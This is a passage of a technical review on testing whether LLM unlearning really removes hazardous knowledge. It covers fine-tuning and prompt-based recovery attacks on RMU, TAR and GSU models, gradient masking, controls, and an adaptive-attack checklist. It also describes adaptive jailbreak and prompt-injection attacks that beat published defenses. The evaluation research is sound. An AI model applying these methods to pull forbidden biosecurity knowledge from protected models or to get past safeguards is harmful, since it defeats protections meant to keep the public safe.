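O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark measured knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, about the same as the earlier TAR model scored with chat formatting. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version that scores each answer without showing the alternatives. Attacking the filtered models by disturbing their internal states worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions but not on this version, so the attack may have made the models better at guessing.

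The fine-tuning attacks did not rule out gradient masking directly, since they all used one learning rate. But masking is an unlikely explanation. The filtered models went through ordinary training, which gives no reason to expect misleading gradients, and the same attack worked on models that had the same architecture and used circuit breaking. Fine-tuning with a better learning rate might still teach the material in fewer than 10,000 steps.

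The result supports the informational claim better than the behavioral one. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defenses, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning when the prompt also included such a passage. Filtering also doesn't help a developer who has already trained the model.

### Sealing the gradient

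*Deep Ignorance* leaves an attacker free to teach the model the missing material. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, try to prevent that by making the model hard to teach. Their method, Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU), relies on the network's activation functions. The simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit's input is negative for every piece of forbidden text, its output and derivative are both zero, so training on that text sends no gradient through it. Smoother activation functions behave similarly for strongly negative inputs.

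GSU first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text and records which units' inputs rise. It then trains the original model to make those inputs strongly negative on such text, while suppressing forbidden answers and preserving normal ones. The short run on the copy, which GSU uses to locate the units, is the closest it comes to simulating an attacker who fine-tunes the model.

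The theoretical argument covers a single step of fine-tuning. To first order, the gain in forbidden ability is at most

$$\eta\,L_F\,\|\Pi_S\,g_a\|_2$$

where g_a is the attacker's gradient, Π_S keeps only the part that affects the forbidden ability, and L_F limits how sharply that ability can change with the weights. A small gradient therefore means a small first step. The bound doesn't cover a full attack of hundreds of steps, which could gradually move the weights to a place where the gradient is large again.

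In a preliminary test, Li, Wang and colleagues used TOFU's fictional authors and a two-billion-parameter model that had never been trained on 20 of them. They applied existing unlearning methods and then fine-tuned the model on facts about those 20. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how much of the answers it could reproduce. Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.112 to 0.326 for the NPO model and from 0.032 to 0.257 for the RMU model, so suppressing an answer in advance evidently did not stop the model from learning it.

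They also measured how much learning passes through the units that their method would pick. Blocking all updates through the top 10% of units reduced the gain from fine-tuning by 24%. Blocking the same number of random units reduced it less, which shows that the selection works. The rest of the gain remained because the model could learn through other units. This test blocked the updates artificially, and GSU's own training might seal the units more effectively.

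In tests on WMDP and TOFU across several model families, GSU resisted later fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods. The threat model lets the attacker choose the loss, optimizer and schedule. But GSU's stated mechanism is vanishing gradients, so its resistance could still be gradient masking even if attacks that use those gradients fail. Only an attack that supplies the missing gradient, as BPDA does, could show how much of GSU's resistance would remain.

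The paper's definition of success also favors the defense. An attack succeeds if the forbidden ability, averaged over the attacker's data and random choices, exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 35%, the attack that fully works on one seed in five would count as a failure, because its average is 33%.

### Edits to finished models

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) asked whether any existing method for editing a finished model could remove an ability, withstand attacks on the weights and spare related skills. They used topics such as geography, film directors and the programming language Perl as harmless stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, and tested open models with up to 8 billion parameters. No method they tested met all three requirements.

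Most of these methods did not involve training against an attacker. In all five runs on Perl, a version of RMU that edited one layer was able to stop after removing at least half of the model's ability, without much harm to Python, Bash or general text. Fine-tuning on eight examples then restored at least half of what each model had lost. Editing all 36 layers was much harder to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps.

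One experiment did include an attacker during training. Proud and Fram trained models to refuse questions about film directors while the training program removed the internal direction associated with refusal. Under a later attack that removed such directions, these models still refused at least 88.8% of the time, while models with ordinary refusal training never refused. But this resistance did not carry over to fine-tuning, which removed the refusals from both kinds of model in eight steps.

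Their test of fine-tuning on Perl swept five learning rates and four amounts of data, with three seeds for each combination. In 13 of the 20 combinations, fine-tuning restored a measurable amount of ability with all three seeds. The other seven were all four combinations at the highest learning rate and three of the four at the second highest. An evaluator who had tried only the highest rate might have concluded that the edit resisted fine-tuning. Because the attacks succeeded elsewhere in the sweep, gradient masking can't explain the paper's main conclusion that the edits failed.

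Proud and Fram also found that rounding can hide a successful attack. Training programs usually keep weights in 32-bit precision, but developers often store and run the finished model in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near a weight of 0.0123, bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a change of less than 0.00003 disappears when the weight is rounded. In the attack with the lowest learning rate, rounding erased 82% of the recovered ability. At learning rates at least ten times higher, almost all of the recovered ability survived, so rounding is not a defense.

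### Telling a stalled optimizer from missing knowledge

A model from which knowledge has truly been removed can still learn from text about it. Its loss on the attacker's training text should fall at an ordinary pace, even if its answers to other questions on the subject improve slowly. If the loss stays flat or shoots up, the attack has not trained the model properly, so its failure doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Several other measurements help distinguish real removal from a failure to train.

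| Measurement | Stalled optimizer | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the attacker's text | Stays flat or spikes | Falls steadily |
| Gradient size in the first steps | Far too large or too small | Similar to an ordinary model's |
| Sweep of learning rates and schedules | Some settings suddenly succeed | Progress is slow even at the best setting |
| Repeats with different seeds | Split between failure and near-full recovery | Similar from run to run |
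| Other abilities after the attack | Often collapse | Mostly survive at moderate learning rates |

TAR showed the pattern listed in the middle column for every row. Evaluators should record the loss curve for each run, because averaging over seeds can make a few sharp recoveries look like slow learning. They should also test the attacked model at both the training precision and the release precision.

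Running the same attack on an undefended model is a weaker check. It shows that the code works, but the best learning rate for that model may be far too high for the defended one, as in the two-weight example. In Tamirisa and colleagues' tests, an attack restored the LLMU model in fewer than 20 steps, but it was impossible to tell from that result that the same settings were unsuitable for TAR.

Both columns can apply to the same model. A model protected by GSU may never have had the knowledge and may also have gradients close to zero. A flat loss curve would then show that the optimizer had stalled, but not whether there was any knowledge to recover.

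## What a successful recovery attack proves

One misclassified image refutes a claim of robustness, but an attack that brings back a forgotten answer may have supplied the answer itself.

### The argument from adversarial defenses

The case for applying the lessons of broken defenses to unlearning has four premises:

1. Developers in both fields claim that attacks within some threat model fail.
2. Evaluators in both fields test this with an optimizer that searches for a damaging input or a change to the weights.
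3. An optimizer that fails for numerical reasons produces the same result as a sound defense or a real removal.
4. A successful attack refutes the claim.

If all four hold, evaluators should attack unlearned models as adaptively as Athalye and colleagues attacked the 2018 defenses, and should treat any successful attack as decisive.

The premise about developers' claims fits behavioral claims best. It fits informational claims less directly, because failed attacks are only evidence that the knowledge is gone. It doesn't fit certified unlearning, which relies on a proof. The premise about optimizers covers gradient-guided prompts and fine-tuning but not repeated sampling, which involves no search. RMU and TAR support the premise about failed optimizers, because in both cases one attack stalled but a better attack on the same model recovered most of the lost accuracy.

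Recovering a fact by fine-tuning is harder to interpret than fooling an image classifier. Fooling a classifier doesn't change the model, so the mistake must be the model's, but fine-tuning changes the model that the unlearning claim is about. If a fine-tuned language model states the erased fact, its weights may have held the fact before the attack, the attack may have taught it, or the model may have guessed or inferred it. (Guessing also complicates leak@k scores.) The result counts against the informational claim only if the weights still held the fact before the attack.

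### Better answers about unfamiliar people

Feng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning can improve a model's accuracy on questions whose answers are not in the training data. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each invented author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others. Its accuracy on those others rose significantly, although they were meant to be about people the model had never encountered. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could mistake it for recovered knowledge.

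They attribute the rise to regularities that the questions share. A language model generated the fictional authors in the questions, and it may have produced certain genres, birthplaces or kinds of wrong answer more often than others. Phi-1.5 may also have learned only how to answer in the required format. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also works only if all ten questions about an author stay on the same side of the split. But under any of these explanations, accuracy after fine-tuning overstates how much an unlearned model has retained.

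The scoring method also changed the results. Fine-tuning restored unlearned models to about their original accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions when Feng and colleagues took the most probable answer letter, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, especially for NPO. With the tuned prompt that Łucki and colleagues had used against RMU, accuracy was 53.9% when scored by letter but 26.3% when the model had to write out the answer. Relearning also tended to take fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data.

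These differences matter more for the behavioral claim, which concerns what a user can get out of the model, than for the informational claim. A model that picks the right letter for 54% of four-option questions must be getting information from somewhere, even if it writes badly. Feng and colleagues suggest that this information could come from the prompt.

### How much a prompt can carry

The prompt was 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so each token can carry about 15 bits and the whole prompt about 1,500. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so Feng and colleagues estimate that the answers to 55% of 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. In principle, the prompt could encode every answer that the attack seemed to recover.

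This estimate is actually too high, because a model that knows nothing already gets a quarter of the questions right. If the correct options are spread evenly, the least information that can raise accuracy to a fraction *a* is, per question,

$$2+a\log_2 a+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{3}$$

For a = 0.55, this is about 0.29 bits, or 380 bits for the whole benchmark. The prompt can hold about four times as many bits as required.

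But a prompt with enough capacity to hold the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. The search that produced this prompt used six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and was never given the answers to the other questions. It also used the original model, which could answer many of them, but only to compare the two models' internal representations on the search's own small set of prompts. More than a thousand other answers are unlikely to have entered the prompt that way.

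A prompt could also raise accuracy by conveying a general rule. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on these questions, and a prompt could state that rule in a few words. A search over six questions might find text with the same effect. This is more plausible than a prompt that encodes the answers, and it could explain much of the rise from 29.9% to 53.9%, though the longest-option rule alone would fall about eight points short of the higher figure.

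Feng and colleagues also tried to demonstrate injection directly. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biosecurity questions until it overfitted, then used the copy to optimize a prompt on seven questions. When they put this prompt in front of the questions for the ordinary model, without the extra training, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers.

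This shows that a tuned prompt can add 14 points to the score of a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, so an evaluator can't treat such a gain as a measure of what unlearning had hidden. But the experiment doesn't show that the prompt contained the answers. Although the copy had trained on all of them, the search optimized the prompt on only seven questions. The ordinary model may have known more biology than its first score suggested, or the prompt may have conveyed a rule such as choosing the longest option.

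Two comparisons would help show where the gain comes from. If a prompt tuned on a copy without the extra training worked equally well, the copy's knowledge of the answers would not matter. If the prompt also raised the score of a model that never learned the biology, such as one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, the gain would have to come from something other than recall.

### An earlier dispute over tuned prompts

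Researchers had already faced this problem with BERT, an early language model whose knowledge they measured with sentences such as "Dante was born in [blank]". Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned prompts on 800 facts of each type and tested them on different facts. Accuracy was 48.6% with the tuned prompts and 31.1% with handwritten ones. One possible explanation is that BERT knew far more than the handwritten prompts had revealed.

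They then tuned prompts for a network with random weights, which had learned no facts. Some answers were still correct, mostly because the prompt made the network give the most common answer every time. In their data, for example, 72% of the places in questions about continents were in Antarctica. Names also provided clues, since an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. A simple classifier that used only the words in each name reached 24.6% accuracy.

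To separate learning from recall, Zhong and colleagues classed a fact as easy if this classifier or a BERT with randomized weights could predict it after training on the same data. Tuned prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 points on the easy facts and by 9 points on the rest. The 9-point gain is better evidence of knowledge BERT already had, although some of the remaining facts may be predictable in ways the controls missed. A later survey, *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), still described it as unclear whether tuned prompts add knowledge to a model.

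A prompt tuned on seven questions has much less data to learn such patterns from. The same kind of control would still be useful for unlearning, because it measures what an attack adds. Feng and colleagues instead recommend limiting how much information attackers may inject. A limit based on capacity would rule out long prompts that contain no answers but allow a short one that conveys a useful rule.

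A stricter proposed test, the adversarial compression ratio, divides the length of an answer by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. A ratio above 1 is supposed to show memorization, since the prompt is shorter than the answer. On biosecurity questions, the median was 2.50 for the original model and 1.25 for RMU. But an optimized prompt token can carry 15 bits, while a token of ordinary text is more predictable and carries far fewer. If the answer's tokens carry 3 bits each, two prompt tokens could specify ten answer tokens, a ratio of 5 even without memorization. A ratio of 1.25 is therefore weak evidence that the RMU model still holds the answer.

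### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an attack that is much less likely to teach the answers. They start from an exact version of the informational claim. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights, and U the unlearning method. The method has fully removed the answer if

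$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

where I is mutual information, which is zero when neither quantity reveals anything about the other. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training text would have said so and the trained weights would have been different. After complete removal, the weights would not differ predictably between the two cases, so nobody could work out the year from them. The definition applies only to questions like this one, which general knowledge can't answer.

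Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack called retraining on T. They randomly divide the forgotten facts into two sets, T and V, which are unrelated enough that knowing T doesn't help anyone guess V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T and tests it on V. If unlearning only stopped the model from outputting a whole class of facts, training on T should undo this for V too, but it can't restore facts in V that are gone from the weights.

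The main tests used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (GradDiff in the leak@k tests) and training on random incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger used plain text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, and tried six learning rates. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same attack. For facts learned in pretraining (dates of historical events, MMLU questions and a version of WMDP without near-duplicates), the rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings that lowered retained accuracy by no more than 5%.

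The recovery rate makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is because it includes correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70%. A model that guesses among four options scores 25%, which counts as a 36% recovery. A rate of 88% means an accuracy of 61.6%, or 81% of the way from guessing to the original score. Picking the best learning rate and training length by accuracy on V adds a small upward bias. On the WMDP questions, training on T could teach the model to choose long answers. Correcting for these problems could lower the 88%, but they are unlikely to explain high recovery on all three datasets, especially on the dates, where all the options are about equally long.

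Deeb and Roger also used a fourth dataset, of random names and birth years, which no model could know without being trained on them. This let them attack a model that had never had the knowledge, as a negative control. The highest accuracy they could get was 31.2%, not far above guessing for the best of many runs, so the attack itself taught the model little or nothing about V.

They also taught a model the birthdays and then used each method to unlearn them. RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those rates are close to the negative control's. These two methods may have removed the birthdays, or hidden them in a way this attack can't undo.

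In an earlier version of the experiment, the attack did recover the information, but a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and the attack could no longer recover most of the information for those two methods. They do not explain why the duplicates helped the attack. Small flaws in the data can change the result of such a test.

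The difference between birthdays and pretrained facts is also a reason for caution about TOFU. Models learn about TOFU's fictitious authors only through fine-tuning, and such facts may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining, so a method that succeeds on TOFU could fail on hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining.

Deeb and Roger also tested their attack on a positive control, a model that they knew still stored the facts after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half, so the weights that held the knowledge didn't change. During unlearning, they also trained the model to retain other people's birthdays, to encourage it to suppress facts person by person. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%.

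The attack could still miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network. It also requires facts that are independent of one another, so it can't test whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. Researchers still use it for suitable facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares methods by accuracy on held-out facts after the attack rather than by the gain in accuracy, which is hard to interpret when the methods start from different levels.

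### Attacking a model that never had the knowledge

On TOFU, the retrained model can serve as the negative control. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned retrained and unlearned models for one pass through the same data. They measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly when given the beginning. A score of 1 means the model needs only the question. The table shows averages over three forget-set sizes for a Llama model with about a billion parameters.

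| Model | Before attack | After training on the retain set | After training on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The retain set doesn't contain the forgotten answers, and training on it did not raise the retrained model's score, so RMU probably did not reach 0.412 by learning the answers from this training. Training on both sets did include the answers, but it raised the retrained model's score by only 0.007, compared with 0.637 for RMU. A single pass was evidently not enough to teach the answers to a model that had never learned them.

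*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, applies a similar rule. It treats recovery as evidence of leftover information only if the unlearned model recovers consistently faster than a model trained only on the retain set, given the same training budget. High accuracy after unlimited training is not enough. The benchmark also includes an attack that rounds the model's weights to 4 bits. Rounding can undo the small weight changes that unlearning made, and it adds no data from which the model could learn an answer. Because rounding might raise scores for unrelated reasons, the benchmark checks whether accuracy also rises on matched control questions.

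Fine-tuning on a different subject can also make it implausible that the attack taught the model the knowledge it recovered. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on biology text restored cybersecurity knowledge that the model had been trained to forget, and the reverse also worked. Biology text can hardly teach a model about software exploits, but it can undo a mechanism that blocks both subjects.

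Even a successful attack can be ambiguous without a negative control. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) studied image classifiers and found that ordinary relearning attacks failed, while a new attack based on clusters in the model's internal features worked. The new attack uses a few forgotten images to rebuild the classifier's final layer. But a good face-recognition network can group photographs of people who weren't in its training data, so a model retrained without the forgotten class might also recognize that class after the same attack.

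### Recovery in one step with no information left

Comparing how fast two models relearn assumes that a model without the knowledge learns slowly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a counterexample. The input x is either −1 or +1, the correct label is the same as the input, and the model outputs ax. After unlearning, a is 0, so the output is always 0 and has no mutual information with the label. The attacker's loss is

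$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2$$

The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1, which makes the model correct on every input. Before the attack, the weight contained no information about the task. The attacker's data supplied the rule, and the model was already set up to learn it easily.

Testing on held-out examples would not have exposed this, because a single example teaches the rule for both inputs. The result doesn't undermine Deeb and Roger's test, which uses birthdays, because a model can't work out one person's birth year from another's, however fast it learns.

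Rosati and colleagues also built a zero-information case on Pythia-160M, a small language model. They froze the model and added a news-topic classifier whose internal representation was the same for every article. Training one matrix in the classifier brought accuracy to 70% after a median of one step. When they shrank the fixed weights that feed this matrix by a factor of 50, the median rose to 306 steps, although the classifier's initial outputs were identical. A higher learning rate would cancel the difference.

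A third experiment shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of control. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny to classify news and then made it unlearn two of the four topics. The unlearned model took an average of 252 steps to relearn them. A pretrained model that had never trained on the news task needed only 75, so general language ability was enough for fast learning. If the only control had been a model with random weights, which had not learned the topics after 1,000 steps, the result might have suggested that the unlearned model had kept something. The pretrained model isn't a perfect control, since it had not learned the two retained topics either.

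These results undercut an inference in *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), which states that "a secret that returns in one gradient step was not removed". The attack trained on the secret itself. The edited model reached the threshold in one step and the unedited model in two, but a model that had never seen the secret might also reach it in one step if it learned quickly. In a more informative test, fine-tuning on background text without the secret never raised the edited model's probability of producing it above 0.0026 in 50 steps. The paper's better evidence that the secret was not removed is a probe that still detected the memorization in the edited model's internal states.

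Slow relearning is equally ambiguous. Rosati and colleagues can change a model's learning speed by multiplying one set of attention weights by a constant and dividing another set by the same constant. The model's outputs stay the same because they depend only on the product of the two sets, as in the earlier two-weight example. In a single paired run with BERT-Tiny, this rescaling reduced relearning from 280 steps to 25.

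Rosati and colleagues applied the same kind of rescaling to two models from *Deep Ignorance*, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They fine-tuned both on WMDP biosecurity questions for 293 steps and tested them on 100 other questions. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model reached 60.0% accuracy and the filtered model 45.3%. Rescaling raised the filtered model to 54.0%, and a different rescaling lowered the unfiltered model to 42.7%. They suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to fine-tuning once evaluators account for this effect.

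Their data don't establish that, because they sped up the filtered model but not the unfiltered one. By their own reasoning, an evaluator should judge each model at its fastest setting. The filtered model's original score is also about what it would get by always choosing the longest option. The experiment does show that the number of steps at one optimizer setting is a poor measure of resistance, which weakens the behavioral case for filtering. It doesn't affect the informational case, because rescaling the weights adds no biology knowledge to the filtered model.

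### Which attacks bear on which claims

A successful attack refutes an unlearning claim only under a condition that depends on the claim. It refutes the informational claim, that the knowledge is no longer in the model, only if the same attack fails on a model that never had the knowledge. The attack must also not supply the answer or a rule that implies it, because then the unlearned model could succeed just by learning faster than the model that never had the knowledge.

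The statistical claim, that unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution, is easier to refute. If it is true, the models still have the same distribution after the same attack, regardless of what they learn from it. Any consistent difference after the attack therefore counts against the claim. This includes a difference in relearning speed, even if the unlearned model relearns more slowly. The evaluator needs several independently retrained models to measure how much they vary by chance.

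The source of the answer usually matters less for the behavioral claim. If a permitted prompt produces the forbidden answer, the claim is false even if the model inferred the answer from facts it was allowed to keep. An attacker who had to provide the answer has extracted nothing, but recovery in one step still refutes a claim that relearning is slow or expensive, even if the weights held no information about the answer.

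| Successful attack | Evidence against the informational claim | Evidence against the behavioral claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the forgotten facts | Weak, because the attack supplies the answers | Refutes a claim that relearning is costly |
| Fine-tuning on some facts and testing on independent ones | Strong if the negative control stays near guessing | Refutes the claim if attackers may fine-tune and have such facts |
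| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Strong if the negative control doesn't improve | Refutes the claim if attackers may fine-tune |
| A prompt tuned on a few questions | Moderate until the same prompt fails on a negative control | Refutes the claim if attackers can find such a prompt and use the answers |
| Rounding the weights | Strong if control questions don't improve too | Refutes the claim if attackers have the weights |

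## An adaptive-attack standard for unlearning claims

Researchers who broke adversarial defenses also worked out why the original evaluations had failed, and their findings together provide a method for testing robustness claims. Most of this method applies to unlearning, but an unlearning test must also show that the attack itself didn't supply the answer.

### How the method developed

Every item on the checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 would have exposed flaws in several published evaluations. A vague threat model is one of the most serious flaws, because then no experiment can contradict the claim. Other items test the attack itself. Doubling the number of steps should not raise its success rate. If the defense is random, the attack should succeed once the evaluator fixes the random draw. An attack that still fails is probably faulty. Anyone who invents a new attack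 should first try it on models with known weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warned against following the list blindly, because a useless defense could pass every item.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defenses had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen recent defenses, most of which had passed an adaptive evaluation, and broke all of them with well-known techniques. The defenses' developers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

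One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, deterministically keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its developers designed it to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between small plateaus, and the gradient reflects only the plateau where the attack is. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations at each step to estimate how the loss changes over a wider area. This cut the strongest version's accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

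Another defense adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change too much. Its developers had already averaged their attack's objective over the noise, but it was the wrong objective. The attack produced wrong labels with unusually high confidence, which the detector flagged, and they reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the image's class scores match those of an ordinary image from another class. When they averaged that objective over the noise, the defense detected none of their attacks.

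They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", so evaluators need a way to tell whether a hand-built attack is any good. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed testing the attack on a deliberately weakened copy of the defense. For each test image, they collect some copies altered well within the permitted limit and others altered right up to it. They keep the defended network but replace its last layer with one that separates the two groups. Every copy at the limit is then an adversarial example, and a sound attack should find at least one.

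The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defenses failed this test, which requires success on 95% of images. One attack succeeded on only 4% because a programming error let part of the network keep changing during the attack. Fixing the error and running more steps raised the attack's success rate to 100%, and the real defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

The test has to be difficult enough that a weak attack can't pass just because random changes also find the planted examples. But if the examples are too rare, even a strong attack can fail. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random changes do much worse. The test can also miss errors in an attack. One attack passed although its developers had aimed it at the model's predicted label instead of the true one,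 so on some images it corrected the model's mistakes.

They compare a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, an attack that fails on the weakened copy is reason enough to disregard the evaluation, even if nobody has broken the defense.

Evaluations of language-model defenses have since repeated many of the old mistakes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads). The original evaluations of most of these defenses found attack success rates near zero, often using fixed lists of known prompts. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against one defense, an automated search succeeded 76% of the time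 without information about how the defense worked and 95% of the time with it.

Automated search alone was not enough. On a subset of the tests, it succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues also found that attacks can cause the models that grade answers to give wrong grades, so they checked every successful attack by hand.

### Nine steps for testing an unlearning claim

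The table adapts these lessons to unlearning. The negative control and the limit on what an attack supplies have no equivalent in the 2019 checklist.

| Step | What the evaluator does | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Name the claim and threat model | States whether the claim is statistical, informational or behavioral, and what attackers may know, change and spend | Black-box results that developers offer as evidence of removal |
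| Aim at the mechanism | Works out how the method changes the model and builds an attack around that | Standard attacks that stall, as they did on RMU and TAR |
| Handle randomness | Averages over any draws made at run time, then repeats the attack with the draws fixed | Noise that weakens the attack, as in parametric noise injection |
| Count attempts | Reports leakage as the number of tries grows | Answers that greedy decoding never produces |
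| Vary seeds and settings | Repeats the attack with other seeds, learning rates and prompt formats | Failures due to luck or a poor setting |
| Run both controls | Checks that the attack succeeds on a model that conceals the knowledge and fails on one that never had it | Attacks that don't work, and guesses that look like leaks |
| Limit what the attack supplies | Keeps the tested answers, and rules that imply them, out of prompts and training data | Attacks that teach the answer |
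| Report the worst result and its budget | Gives the strongest attack's result and the total cost of all runs | Averages that hide successful attacks |
| Release what others need | Publishes models, code, settings and controls | Errors that the developers overlooked, such as TAR's faulty random seeds |

How much access evaluators should give the attacker depends on the harm. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* observes that most published evaluations assume a black-box attacker. It argues that suppression may be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge calls for true removal. The survey also describes a "gray-box" attacker, who knows the model's architecture or which unlearning method the developer used. Evaluators should normally give the attacker at least that much information.

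To design an attack on an unlearning method's mechanism, an evaluator needs to know what the method changed in the model. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) found that the leading methods for image classifiers either badly damaged the model's internal representations or changed little except the last layer. The second group scored well on tests of the model's outputs. For those methods, the obvious adaptive test is to discard the last layer and train a new one, with a retrained model as the negative control.

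Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, which is sensible when an attack can't succeed by chance. But on four-option questions, a model that guesses independently under each of eight attacks will get about 90% of the questions right at least once. The negative control therefore has to be tested with the same attacks, using the same rule for picking the best result.

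### Testing whether an RMU model resists prompts

To apply these steps to RMU, which steers a model's activations on hazardous text toward a random vector, suppose a company says its RMU model resists prompt attacks. This is a behavioral claim, but the attacker is still undefined. In a testable version, the attacker would be a customer who knows the company used RMU, sees only outputs and token scores, and can send up to 1,000 prompts. The claim would then be that this customer cannot get correct written answers from the RMU model more often than from a model that never learned the subject.

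The company might regard RMU's random vector as a secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the developer can easily replace it and attackers can't work it out from the model's answers. Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector added to a classifier's output, which an attacker can find by subtraction. RMU's vector is harder to find from outside because it is inside the network, but replacing it means repeating the unlearning.

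The evaluator should therefore use full access to the weights and the vector to search for prompts, then submit them through the company's ordinary interface. If a thorough search finds nothing, a customer is unlikely to do better. If it finds a prompt that works, the evaluator still has to check whether a customer could find one too, perhaps by tuning a prompt on an open-weight RMU model and submitting it to the company's model.

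The first gradient-guided attack on RMU tried to make the model begin a particular answer, and its gradients probably vanished. An adapted attack aims both to keep the prompt's representation away from the random vector and to get a correct answer. An objective that includes only the first aim is what Tramèr and colleagues call inconsistent, because an attack could achieve it perfectly and still fail. This could happen with RMU, since some of the text that restored its multiple-choice accuracy left the model unable to hold a conversation.

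The evaluator should also try attacks that don't rely on exact gradients. One option is the wide-area estimate that broke k-Winners-Take-All, but because prompts consist of separate tokens, the perturbations would have to replace tokens or alter their embeddings. Another is a search that learns from the scores of earlier attempts. Nasr and colleagues used such a search to defeat circuit breaking, which also disrupts internal representations, in every case they tested. Circuit breaking was meant to stop jailbreaks rather than remove knowledge, so the result shows only that this type of attack is worth trying.

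RMU makes no random draws at run time, so the ordinary model already serves as the fixed-seed version. The first attack failed on it, and under the 2019 checklist's rule, that was a reason to suspect the attack. But the random vector varies between training runs, so the evaluator should unlearn several copies with different vectors. A prompt that works on only one copy might stop working if the company drew a new vector.

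The evaluator also needs to test enough questions. To show with 95% confidence that an attack succeeds less than 5% of the time, it must fail on 59 questions in a row, but RMU's developers tried theirs on only two prompts. For each question, the evaluator should sample enough answers to estimate the chance that the model leaks the information within 1,000 tries. The questions should ask for written answers, because repeated guessing solves almost any multiple-choice question.

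The positive control is the hardest part to build. The original model can't serve as one because it has no random vector to get past. Following Zimmermann and colleagues, the evaluator could train an RMU model with a deliberate gap. Training would push the model's representations of hazardous text toward the random vector as usual, but would preserve the original representations when the text followed any phrase on a chosen list. Prompts that recover the knowledge would then exist by construction, and the attack would have to find one without seeing the list. With a single rare phrase, every search might fail, so the evaluator would start with a short list and add phrases until the attack worked, then confirm that random text did much worse.

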